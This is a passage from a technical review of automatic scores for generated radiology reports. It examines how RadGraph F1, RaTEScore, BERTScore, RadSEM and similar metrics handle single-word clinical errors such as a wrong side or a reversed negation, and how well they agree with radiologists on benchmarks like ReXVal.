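*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues that extraction errors keep the RadGraph F1 of a perfectly faithful report well below 1. This can happen when the report is worded differently from the reference. A verbatim copy scores 1 because the extractor makes the same errors on both texts. A candidate with one wrong word benefits in much the same way, since nearly all of its text matches the reference. A full rewrite gives the extractor new chances to make errors, so extraction errors tend to favour a near-copy with a dangerous mistake over a faithful rewrite.

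### What RaTEScore and RadCliQ inherit

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, set out to recognise synonyms while staying sensitive to negation. Their extractor sorts entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality and non-disease. The "non-" types are for findings and diseases that the report rules out. A second model, trained on medical terms and their definitions, converts each entity's name into a vector, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" should end up close together. As in BERTScore, each entity then takes as its partner the entity in the other report with the most similar name:

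similarity = cos(names) if the types match, or p × cos(names) if they differ

Here p is a penalty factor. The program averages these similarities as BERTScore does, but weights them by pair of types. Zhao and colleagues fitted p and the weights to radiologists' ratings.

If "No pneumothorax" loses its "No", the entity's name stays the same but its type changes, so the similarity falls from 1 to p. With N equally weighted entities and everything else identical, the score is 1 − (1 − p)/N. The formula penalises the reversal, but averaging shrinks the penalty as the number of entities grows. For illustration, p = 0.5 and N = 20 would lower the score by 0.025.

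Naming the wrong side incurs no penalty for mismatched types, because "right lower lobe" and "left lower lobe" are both anatomy. Only the cosine similarity between the names can reflect the error, so the score shares this weakness with BERTScore. There is also no type for uncertain findings.

The type weights partly solve the problem of counting all findings equally. Zhao and colleagues argue that a match between two abnormalities should count for more than a match between two normal findings, because readers assume that body parts are normal unless told otherwise. This makes sense for routine statements, but "no pulmonary embolism" gets the same weight as any other finding of its type, even when it answers the doctor's main question.

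RaTEScore covers many types of scans and body regions, but its extractor reaches an F1 of only 0.571 across them. RaTEScore still ranked a rewrite that used synonyms above one that reversed the meaning in 67% of cases, compared with 46% for RadGraph F1.

RadCliQ extracts nothing new from the reports. It combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1 in a linear regression that predicts how many errors radiologists would count:

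predicted errors = a + b₁ × BLEU + b₂ × BERTScore + b₃ × CheXbert similarity + b₄ × RadGraph F1

The formula is linear, so an edit changes the prediction by the weighted sum of the changes in the four scores. When a long report names the wrong side, CheXbert similarity hardly changes, and the other three scores fall by a few hundredths or less. The regression can rescale these small changes, but it rescales the changes from harmless rewording by the same factors. It is fitted to the total number of errors, including insignificant ones, so dangerous errors get no special weight. A combination like this can agree better with radiologists on average and still miss the errors that all its components miss.

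RadGraph F1 remains in use: *CODA* (2026), an October paper on a clinical AI model, includes it among its scores for generated reports.

### A separate score for left and right

Researchers can score one attribute on its own instead of reweighting the whole graph. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) does this for laterality. The method extracts the RadGraph entities "left", "right", "left lung" and "right lung" from both reports, keeps only the entities and relations connected to them, and applies the usual matching rules to what remains. In the example report, naming the wrong side would lower the score for "right" from 1 to 0 because the candidate no longer contains the word, and the rest of the report would not offset the error.

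Baba and colleagues used the laterality score to compare two systems for writing chest X-ray reports. The first has separate models describe the left, right and central parts of the image, and a fourth model combines their drafts. The second uses a single model. On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary RadGraph F1 was 0.316 for the first system and 0.299 for the second. The gap in laterality score was much wider for "right" (0.277 against 0.142) and modest for "left" (0.184 against 0.144). The draft from the model assigned to the right side scored 0.257 for "right" and 0.001 for "left", which shows that the score responds to side.

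It does not cover every error of side because its word list omits "bilateral" and "both". A candidate that correctly writes "bilateral effusions" for "left and right effusions" therefore matches neither side. Writing "both lungs" for "left lung" counts only as a missing "left", as if the candidate had not mentioned a side. By contrast, the grading instructions in *RadSight* (2026), which are for answers to questions about radiology images, explicitly score this error as zero.

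The result also depends on whether "connected" includes only direct links. If it does, the score for "right" depends on whether "right" modifies "pleural", but not on whether the finding there is a large effusion. A report that swapped the sides of a large and a small effusion would still score 1, as would one that moved a nodule from the right upper lobe to the right lower lobe.

Negation, size, severity and certainty would each need its own score. Change over time already has one, Temporal Entity F1, which compares words such as "worsening" and "stable". Baba and colleagues did not test whether their laterality score agrees with radiologists' counts of left-right errors.

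## What happens when one word is changed on purpose?

Several research groups have tested what the formulas predict by deliberately editing real reports. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, which ranged from replacing a single "the" to printing a whole report twice. The choice of harmless edit strongly affects the results.

### Wrong words and missing words

Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, ran an early test of single-term substitutions. They edited 440 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR by hand. In 187 edits, they changed a word giving a finding's location, such as "left" to "right" or "basal" to "apical" (the bottom and top of the lung). In another 95, they changed the finding's severity. For comparison, they made 133 harmless edits, replacing an uninformative word, such as "the" or "there", with the placeholder that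 language models use for an unknown word.

| Score | Uninformative word replaced | Location changed | Severity changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| BERTScore | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CheXbert | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| VLScore | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

BLEU-4 averaged 0.95 whether the edit removed a word like "the" or put a finding in the wrong place, which matches the calculated loss for a one-word change in a report of about 50 words. CheXbert gave reports with location errors a perfect score, as expected, since its labels do not record location. RadGraph F1 dropped, but reports with a misplaced finding still averaged 0.93.

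BERTScore looks even worse, because it scored reports with misplaced findings higher than reports with "the" replaced by a placeholder. The placeholder may explain this, since radiologists don't write it and its vector is unlikely to resemble that of "the", whereas "left" and "right" have similar vectors. Replacing "the" with "this" would have been a fairer comparison. The RadGraph F1 results may reflect the same problem. The placeholder edits changed no findings, so they would have scored 1 with a perfect extractor, but they averaged 0.97. The figures for location and severity don't depend on the placeholder.

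VLScore, which Dawidowicz and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also uses the X-ray. A model trained on images and their reports turns the image, the reference and the candidate into three points in one space, where an image should lie close to its own report. If T is the area of the triangle between the three points, then

VLScore = max(1 − T/C, 0)

Here C is 890, chosen to fit the largest triangle in a set of 200 report pairs. A verbatim copy puts two corners in the same place, so the area is 0 and the score is 1. Dawidowicz and colleagues picked a model that had learned to find the one report belonging to an image. They argue that this training pushes reports apart much more when they differ in details that distinguish patients than when they differ in stock phrases. The results in the table fit that argument, although the same team designed both the score and the test. The area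 is also 0 whenever the three corners lie on one line, so in principle a candidate far from both the image and the reference could still score 1.

The dataset also includes larger edits, in which Dawidowicz and colleagues deleted either a sentence that named an abnormality or an unimportant one, such as a note about calling a nurse. BLEU-4 averaged 0.74 in both cases. RadGraph F1 averaged 0.82 without the abnormality sentence and 0.93 without the unimportant one.

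They also took 207 reports with no abnormal findings and compared each with a normal template. Each pair is clinically equivalent, yet BLEU-4 averaged 0.15 and RadGraph F1 0.23, far below the 0.95 and 0.93 for reports with a misplaced finding. The two groups cover different patients, and the template shares much less wording with a report than a one-word edit does. But systems also describe normal findings in their own words, so the comparison is realistic. VLScore correctly scored the equivalent reports higher, at 0.85 versus 0.72 for those with a misplaced finding.

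### Harmless edits with less context

In *ReEvalMed*, Li and colleagues tested nine scores on 400 pairs of chest X-ray texts. A language model rewrote one of 12 aspects of each text, such as a location, a measurement or a negation, and clinicians checked every pair. Half of the pairs contain a clinically significant error, and the rest differ harmlessly. The table gives the average scores out of 100. AlignScore, a general-purpose score, estimates whether one text supports the claims in another.

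| Score | Significant errors | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78 | 42 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81 | 59 |
| ROUGE-L | 88 | 66 |
| METEOR | 89 | 70 |
| RaTEScore | 89 | 76 |
| AlignScore | 72 | 63 |
| BERTScore | 97 | 93 |
| GREEN | 74 | 75 |
| CheXbert F1 | 88 | 90 |

The dangerous texts averaged higher than the harmless ones on seven of the nine scores. The confidence intervals for the two averages do not overlap on six of those seven, all except AlignScore. Li and colleagues ran no significance tests, because they did not aim to rank the scores.

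The gaps may not come only from how dangerous the edits are, because the two sets also differ in how much of the surrounding report they keep. In the pairs with significant errors, Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they cut the surrounding text, sometimes down to the edited part alone, so that a score could not look robust just because the texts shared many words. This is a reasonable way to make the robustness test harder, but it also lowers the harmless average relative to the dangerous one. Under BLEU-4, a one-word change lowers the score by about 26 points more in an 11-word text than in a 60-word one, so a gap of that size could arise from length alone. BLEU's actual gap was 37 points, and the averages don't show how much of it comes from the missing context.

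Among significant errors, texts with a wrong location averaged 99 on BERTScore, almost 100 on CheXbert F1 and 90 on RadGraph F1. For negation errors, the averages were 98, 69 and 89. CheXbert F1 was much lower for negation errors, probably because reversing a negation often changes one of its labels. BLEU, ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1, RaTEScore and GREEN all penalized errors of size or distance less than any other group. This fits the finding by Frias that text encoders miss altered quantities more often than negations.

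Each of these group averages comes from only ten pairs, and not every edit replaces a single term. The categories also overlap. One published example of a stylistic error gets the side wrong, changing an effusion that is "left greater than right" to fluid that is "more on the right".

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall steadily as errors get worse. They rewrote four reports at five levels of severity: a change of style, a minor factual error, one significant error, several significant errors, and a contradiction within the report. All the scores rose from the minor error to the single significant error, and again from several significant errors to the contradiction.

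Both rises occurred where less of the text was rewritten. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the minor errors changed more of the wording than the single significant error, and a contradiction needs only a short insertion. One of their minor errors replaces "mild cardiomegaly" with "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", which is arguably not an error. The test used only four reports at each level, so it is best read as an illustration.

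### Are the harmless edits harmless?

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) edited reports on lower-back MRI scans, where assigning a problem to the wrong disc could misdirect treatment. They applied fixed substitution rules to each report and compared the result with the original. On their scale, an exact copy scores 100 and a report of the same length made up of random words scores 0.

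| Edit | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Negations reversed | 6.6% |
| Disc level changed | 5.3% |
| Medical terms exchanged | 5.5% |
| Paraphrase | 6.6% |
| Structural changes | 11.5% |

BLEU fell by 14.2% for the paraphrases and 12.6% for the structural changes. Palau and colleagues conclude that standard scores penalise changes in style more heavily than diagnostic errors. BERTScore, though, fell by the same amount for paraphrasing as for reversing the negations.

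The larger fall for structural changes mostly reflects added text rather than rewording. These edits either add stock phrases, such as "This concludes the MRI report", or print the whole report twice. Most doctors would object to a report printed twice, even if every finding were right. One of the stock phrases, "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", is also a clinical claim.

The choice of synonyms is also questionable. The paper's example of a harmless paraphrase replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", but these are different findings in standard spine terminology. A bulge extends around much of the disc's edge, while a protrusion is a localised herniation. The supplement lists safer substitutions, such as "slight" for "mild" and "observed" for "noted". If most of the paraphrases were like these, the 6.6% is a fair estimate.

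The figure for exchanged medical terms is harder to interpret. Some exchanges change the diagnosis ("disc bulge" and "disc herniation"), and others do not ("stenosis" and "narrowing"). The main text describes all of them as changing the meaning, but the supplement describes all of them as preserving it.

Some of the supposedly dangerous edits may also be harmless. The disc-level rules swap the two lowest discs, L4-L5 and L5-S1, so a report that describes the same bulge at both means the same thing after the edit. The negation rules leave a report with no negations unchanged. In other reports, the rules replace several words, so none of these percentages measures the effect of a single wrong word.

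Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, used a more clearly harmless edit. In reports on CT scans of the heart's arteries, they replaced half of the severity words with equivalent percentages, for example "80% stenosis" for "severe stenosis". CIDEr fell by 0.50, but their own score did not fall. Their score extracts the vessel, segment and severity of each finding, so a percentage and its equivalent word should get the same severity grade.

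Ye and colleagues tested omissions, not wrong words such as "mild" for "severe" or one artery for another. They randomly deleted between 0% and 100% of the key clinical information and fitted a straight line to the scores. The slope was 1.00 for their own score and 0.32 for BERTScore, so removing all the key information from a complete report would lower its BERTScore by about a third of a point. The test reports came from the same hospital as the cases used to set the weights of Ye and colleagues' score, so that score's result may not carry over fully to reports written elsewhere.

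### Counting the errors

*CTest-Metric* took another approach, using a language model to insert one, two or "multiple" errors into reference reports on chest CT scans. The table shows how far two scores fell from a perfect 1.

| Errors inserted | Fall in RadGraph F1 | Fall in GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Multiple | 0.40 | 0.61 |

BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with multiple errors. Most of the edits changed a side or a negation, but nobody independently checked that the model had made them as instructed. The RadGraph F1 results suggest that it changed more than one word at a time. A wrong side that breaks one link should lower RadGraph F1 by about 0.04 in an average chest X-ray report, and by less in a CT report, which tends to be longer. Yet one error lowered it by 0.09.

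The same study had a language model rephrase the candidate reports of seven systems without changing their clinical content. The word-matching scores fell by between 1% and 49%. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on the system. These changes cannot be compared directly with the loss of 0.02 for multiple errors, because the two tests use different scales. The error test starts from a perfect copy and reports the loss in points, while the rephrasing test starts from generated reports and gives the change as a percentage of their original score. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would count as 50%. The study therefore shows that rephrasing can change scores a great deal, but it does not show that rephrasing lowers scores more than a dangerous error does.

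Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, came closer to holding the amount of rewording constant. They prepared five versions of each of 2,448 hospital reports on X-ray, CT and MRI scans:

1. The wording changes but the meaning does not.
2. One abnormal finding becomes normal.
3. Two abnormal findings become normal.
4. All abnormal findings become normal.
5. Every statement reverses, so normal findings become abnormal and abnormal ones normal.

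Yang and colleagues substituted synonyms in all five versions, so the harmless one has no advantage or disadvantage in wording. A good score should fall at every step.

| Score | Neighbouring versions in the right order | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 95.0% | 81.9% |
| RaTEScore | 70.5% | 22.4% |
| BLEU-4 | 60.9% | 8.0% |
| GREEN | 55.7% | 5.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 52.2% | 2.5% |

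ROUGE-L did little better than random scores, which would put 50% of neighbouring versions in the right order and get all five right less than 1% of the time. Ties count as failures, which especially lowers GREEN's figures because it often gave two versions the same score.

Word-matching scores can rise at the last step. Making every abnormal finding normal removes the vocabulary of disease from the report, but reversing every statement brings much of it back, which can increase the overlap with the reference. A report in which every statement is wrong can then score higher than one that only misses the abnormalities.

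RadSEM, the score that Yang and colleagues were testing, avoids this by refusing any credit for contradictions. GPT-5 splits both reports into sentences with one finding each, then pairs sentences that have the same meaning or differ only in how specific they are. It must not pair statements that could not both be true, such as "effusion" and "no effusion". Fixed code then calculates an F1 for abnormal findings and another for normal ones:

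F1 = 2M / (2M + U₁ + U₂)

M is the credit for matched sentences, and U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of unmatched sentences in the reference and the candidate. A pair earns less than full credit if one sentence is more general than the other or lacks some of its details. The final score is 0.9 × the abnormal F1 + 0.1 × the normal F1.

The earlier example reads, "There is a large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen." If the candidate report puts the effusion on the left, its effusion sentence should not match the one in the reference report. The abnormal F1 is then 0 and the final score is 0.1, compared with 0.70 for BLEU-4. Replacing "large" with "sizeable" should not lower the score. However, a single error lowers the score less in a longer report. If one of ten abnormal findings were on the wrong side, the score would be 0.91.

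RadSEM may also give a high score to a report with a wrong measurement. It treats size as a detail of a finding and applies only a mild penalty when every sentence is paired with one in the other report. If GPT-5 paired a 3-cm mass with an 8-cm mass, the score would be about 0.89 or higher, even if the mass were the only abnormal finding.

The five-version test does not settle this, because it includes no edits to side, size or severity alone. Its smallest error changes a whole abnormal finding into a normal one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test also suits RadSEM unusually well. They prepared the test reports with the same sentence-splitting rules that RadSEM uses for scoring, and used GPT-5 for both.

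### A dangerous and a harmless version of the same report

The most direct test of a reversed ranking is to make two edited versions of a text, one that keeps its meaning and one that reverses it, and see which scores higher. Yang and colleagues did this with 599 of the examples that Zhao and colleagues had used to test RaTEScore, each with a synonym version and an opposite-meaning version. RadSEM scored the synonym version higher in 597 cases and GREEN in 587. RaTEScore did so in 374, BLEU-4 in 293 and ROUGE-L in 283. The two word-matching scores, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, were right less than half the time, although ties again counted as failures and BLEU-4 can easily give both versions of a short text a score of zero.

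Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, made a similar comparison by changing the side of a finding in one sentence of a report and comparing the result with harmless rewrites of the same report. When they represented each whole report by a single vector, the wrong-side version scored lower than the harmless rewrite in only 9.7% of comparisons in one collection and 7.4% in another, where chance would give 50%. They had trained their encoder specifically to separate left from right, and it was right more than 98% of the time in controlled examples where only the side changed. In a full report, the rest of the text outweighed that difference. GREEN scored the wrong-side version lower in 81% and 78% of the same kind of comparison.

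The harmless rewrites included full paraphrases and condensed versions, which change far more of the text than naming the wrong side does. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on how much real reports vary. Jeong and colleagues found that radiologists judged reference reports rewritten in another style to be at least as realistic as the originals in 92.7% of 480 pairs. Most of the scores they examined were sensitive to these changes in style. Since radiologists would plausibly write that way, a score for generated reports has to handle extensive harmless rewording.

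A test in which the two edits are equally large would still be useful. *AgentsEval* (2026) describes a design that could help, with three levels of paraphrase and three levels of changed meaning. Its mildest change of meaning is something like "tiny lesion" to "small lesion", which would rarely affect treatment, so the test would also need small edits that are more dangerous.

### Which results hold up?

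The evidence is strongest that metrics "reward" dangerous reports in the mildest sense, by giving them near-maximum scores, because neither the placeholder nor the missing context affects this finding. Hand-edited reports with a misplaced finding still scored 0.95 or above on BLEU-4, BERTScore and CheXbert. Li and colleagues found much the same for BERTScore and CheXbert with a different set of edits. RadGraph F1 penalises these errors only a little more.

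Scores often rank a report with a dangerous error above a harmless version when the harmless version is extensively rewritten. Tests that make both kinds of edit to the same text support this without relying on *ReEvalMed*, where the context is uneven. They do not show that any score favours a dangerous word change over an equally small harmless one. None of these experiments trained a system on a score, so they do not test the most serious possibility, that such training encourages dangerous mistakes.

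## Do the scores agree with radiologists?

Researchers usually validate a score by comparing it with the number of errors radiologists count when they read each candidate report beside its reference. A good score should fall as the count rises. The result depends heavily on which candidates the radiologists read. In ReXVal, a benchmark used to validate many recent scores, the candidates often differ from their references in several places at once, so a score can agree well with radiologists on ReXVal and still miss a single changed word.

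### How Kendall's tau works

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a radiologist and a score both judge these four candidates:

| Candidate | Errors counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmless rewording | 0 | 0.80 |
| B: one finding on the wrong side | 1 | 0.95 |
| C: two findings missing | 2 | 0.60 |
| D: four invented findings | 4 | 0.30 |

Four reports make six pairs. In five of them, the report with fewer errors has the higher score. The exception is A and B. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

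tau = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67

This score ranks a report with a dangerous mistake above a faithful one, yet its tau of 0.67 is higher than that of any word-matching score or extractor on the full ReXVal benchmark. Tau weights every pair equally, regardless of the clinical stakes.

Error counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common. Most studies therefore use a variant, tau-b:

tau-b = (agreeing − disagreeing) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

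Here n is the number of pairs, t₁ the number tied on errors and t₂ the number tied on score. If C had only one error, it would tie with B, and tau-b would be 3/√(5 × 6), or 0.55.

Xu and colleagues give good agreement a negative sign. All the figures below have the sign turned round, so that 1 is best.

### What ReXVal found

In *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe choosing 50 chest X-ray studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each study, they searched the training set for the report that scored highest against the reference under each of four metrics, BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1. The four candidates are therefore real reports about other patients.

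Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates without knowing which score had retrieved which report. They sorted the errors into six categories: an invented finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier study that isn't in the reference, and an omitted change since an earlier study. They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

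The table shows how well the scores agreed with the total error counts. Corbière and colleagues collected the later figures from other papers.

| Score | Original analysis | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| CheXbert vector similarity | 0.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L | – | 0.56 |
| RadCliQ | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The original analysis gave very narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.497 to 0.503 for BERTScore, which made the ranking look reliable. The later interval for BERTScore runs from 0.40 to 0.56, which is more believable for 200 candidates from 50 studies. With an interval this wide, the original figures for the four single scores are too close together to rank them.

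The figures also depend on how each score is implemented. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.47 for RadGraph F1 on the same benchmark, not 0.57. Xu and colleagues point out that versions of RadGraph F1 differ in what they accept as a match, and that papers have run BERTScore with different language models and settings. The original BLEU figure was for BLEU-2, which matches sequences of at most two words. ReXVal uses only the impression sections, which are often short, and BLEU-4 gives many short texts a score of zero, so a switch to BLEU-4 might explain why the later BLEU figure is lower.

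### Why RadCliQ's figures differ

RadCliQ's agreement with radiologists on ReXVal ranges from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the paper. One reason is that the name covers more than one formula. The first version was a regression on just two scores, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

The formula's tau of 0.52 came from the same 200 candidates that its developers had used to fit it, which tends to inflate the result. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes a version that combines four scores.

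Papers also test RadCliQ on different comparisons. *CRIMSON* counts only significant errors and splits the candidates into four groups of 50 by the score that retrieved them. RadCliQ's tau is between 0.12 and 0.35 in these groups. It does worse in every group than BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1, three of its own components, so the smaller groups and different count can't fully explain the result. A regression fitted to radiologists' counts would not normally do worse than all three. The software is a more likely cause, and Xu and colleagues list RadCliQ among the scores that are hard to replicate.

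BLEU's agreement with radiologists also depended greatly on which metric had retrieved the candidate reports. Its tau was 0.52 on the reports that BLEU had retrieved and 0.13 on those that RadGraph F1 had retrieved.

### Why a high correlation can hide a missed word

Even the closest match from another patient can leave out a lot. In one ReXVal study, the reference mentions low lung volumes, crowded lung markings and partial collapse at both lung bases, but the report retrieved using RadGraph F1 mentions only the low volumes. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch on the benchmark and found that the candidate reports correctly conveyed only 42% of the critical and urgent findings in the references.

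When reports differ this much, even very crude measures can agree with radiologists. The candidate's word count alone has a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, which is higher than the later figures for BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1, and almost as high as RadCliQ's. Longer reports probably contain more findings that the reference doesn't support. But word count can't detect a change from "left" to "right", because the number of words stays the same.

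Wrong locations are also uncommon in ReXVal. The reports that BLEU retrieved averaged 0.81 invented findings and only 0.11 wrong locations, so a score that doesn't measure location could still agree with radiologists almost as well. The reports that CheXbert similarity retrieved averaged 0.23 wrong locations, about twice as many, which is consistent with CheXbert's labels not recording side.

Agreement differs when the candidates are edited copies of the reference. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) used 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style and then changed a few lines, for example by reporting a condition that the original had ruled out. An internal medicine specialist and a radiology resident counted the errors. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the six hospitals, using Spearman's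 coefficient, which also runs from −1 to 1.

| Score | Against the original report | Against the restyled report |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |

A negative correlation means that reports with more errors tended to score higher. BLEU-2 had a negative correlation at every hospital, even when the reference and the candidate were in the same style.

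Banerjee and colleagues also looked at the worst failures. One candidate report scored 0.42 on BLEU-2 with six errors, including giving the wrong side for a catheter and a chest drain, but it kept much of the original wording. Another scored only 0.09 with a single error. It was mostly correct but much longer than its reference because it spelled out what was normal. They found that the errors in the overrated reports tended to affect only one or two words each.

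The individual correlations are imprecise because each hospital had 40 reports, usually with one reader per report. But the error counts were not just noise, since a GPT-4-based score had correlations of 0.52 to 0.78 with them for the restyled reports.

### Three newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks use candidates from other sources. The averages below come from Corbière and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

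| Benchmark | Candidates | Source of candidates | Errors per report | Share judged significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 | Reports on other patients | 1.64 | 71% |
| RadEvalExpert | 624 | Three report-writing systems | 4.67 | 84% |
| RadPref | 200 | Language models | 2.64 | 52% |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 | Rewritten references with inserted errors | 2.64 | 29% |

Xu and colleagues built RadEvalExpert from 208 chest X-ray references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions). Three systems each wrote a candidate for every reference. Radiologists used the ReXVal categories and added one for poor grammar or readability.

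*CRIMSON* introduced RadPref, a set of 100 reference reports with two candidate reports each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference) and recorded its errors. The paper describes a mixture of generated, retrieved and edited candidates, but according to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data has one report generated by MedGemma, a medical language model, and one by GPT.

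MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues' benchmark of CT reports with inserted errors, covers 50 chest studies and 50 studies of the abdomen and pelvis. Each reference report has three versions, rewritten in the same new style and at similar length so that they differ mainly in content. Four board-certified radiologists shared the readings.

The next table shows agreement with total error counts, except for RadEvalExpert, where the figures are for significant errors.

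| Measure | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

On MetricEval-BodyCT, a report's word count has almost no relationship with its number of errors, and neither do its BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore results. The restyling is part of the reason, because these scores also depend on how far each study's new style departs from the original. Real systems also write in their own style, so the same problem could affect their scores.

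On RadEvalExpert, counting words works better than any of the six scores. These figures pool all the candidates, so they compare reports on different patients, and a complicated case may produce more errors whichever system writes the report. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same study, BLEU rose from −0.03 to 0.15, almost level with BERTScore. Both values are still low, and they cover different sets of studies (89 for BLEU and 188 for BERTScore) because the method leaves out studies in which a score does not separate the candidates.

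The older scores do much better on RadPref. If the GPT-written candidates are mostly edited references, they would share more wording with the reference than the MedGemma reports do, and probably have fewer errors. A word-matching score could then rank the better report higher just because it was edited from the reference.

### Do radiologists agree with each other?

All of these benchmarks treat radiologists' error counts as the standard, but radiologists often disagree, especially about which errors matter. On MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement between two radiologists reading the same report had a tau of 0.69 for total errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. RadPref's radiologists also agreed less on significant errors (0.77) than on all errors (0.89).

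Some of the gap on MetricEval-BodyCT may be statistical. The radiologists logged an average of only 0.77 significant errors per reading, so many reports had none or one, and a single difference of opinion could change the ranking. But they agreed fairly well on specific types of error, with a tau of 0.66 for wrong locations and 0.82 for wrong measurements. This suggests that they can usually see when a report gives the wrong location or size, but find it harder to judge whether the mistake would change the patient's care.

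The ReXVal radiologists also differed in how many significant errors they counted. Ostmeier and colleagues found that pairs of radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 errors per report, from 0.50 for the closest pair to 1.37 for the furthest apart. These are large differences when the average report has only 1.17 significant errors.

Li and colleagues reanalysed the same annotations by category. They calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of radiologists, which measures how closely their two sets of counts follow a straight line, and averaged the results. The ranges below cover the four groups of candidates.

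| Error category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these annotations is not enough to show that a score is clinically reliable. They also note that the radiologists did not record their reasons, so nobody can tell why one of them considered an error significant and another did not.

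The correlations are low partly because some errors are rare. If most reports have no location error, a few disputed ones can sharply lower the correlation. Averaging the six radiologists' counts also removes some of the noise, so the average count is a better standard than the table suggests. The average is weakest for wrong locations and severities, the categories that matter most for single-term substitutions.

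Disagreement also makes it hard to define human-level performance. Ostmeier and colleagues report agreement of 0.48 to 0.64 between ReXVal's radiologists, while Corbière and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of 0.81. A score with a tau of 0.63, such as GREEN, is therefore on par with the experts if the first range is used, but well below them if the standard is 0.81.

A score can agree with radiologists better than they agree with each other. If two radiologists' counts are noisy estimates of the same true number, a perfect score would do this. So RadMatch's agreement of 0.45 with radiologists on the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, compared with 0.40 between the radiologists, doesn't mean that it judges significance better than a radiologist does.

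### Errors that are significant by design

Controlled tests avoid this disagreement because their designers decide in advance which edits are dangerous. The 29% on MetricEval-BodyCT shows that this can be risky, since its developers had intended every inserted error to be significant.

The radiologists also missed or accepted some of the inserted errors. The candidates contain 1,072 inserted errors, and two radiologists read each candidate, so they had 2,144 chances to log one. They logged 460 significant errors, about one for every five chances. This rate is rough because some of the logged errors do not correspond to inserted ones.

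In 32 readings of candidates with no inserted errors, the radiologists logged only three errors and called none of them significant, so they were neither careless nor simply finding fault with everything. In the other candidates, 57% of the errors they logged were invented findings, and they judged 71% of those insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. Judging from the rounded percentages, the radiologists dismissed the remaining errors about as often.

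This weakens some conclusions from controlled edits more than others. If an edit moves a finding from the left lung to the right and the score stays at 0.99, the score has barely changed despite a factual error, whether or not the error would have changed treatment. But a claim that a score penalises dangerous errors less than harmless ones also depends on whether the errors were labelled correctly. If some of the edits labelled "dangerous" are harmless, a high average score for that group is partly justified.

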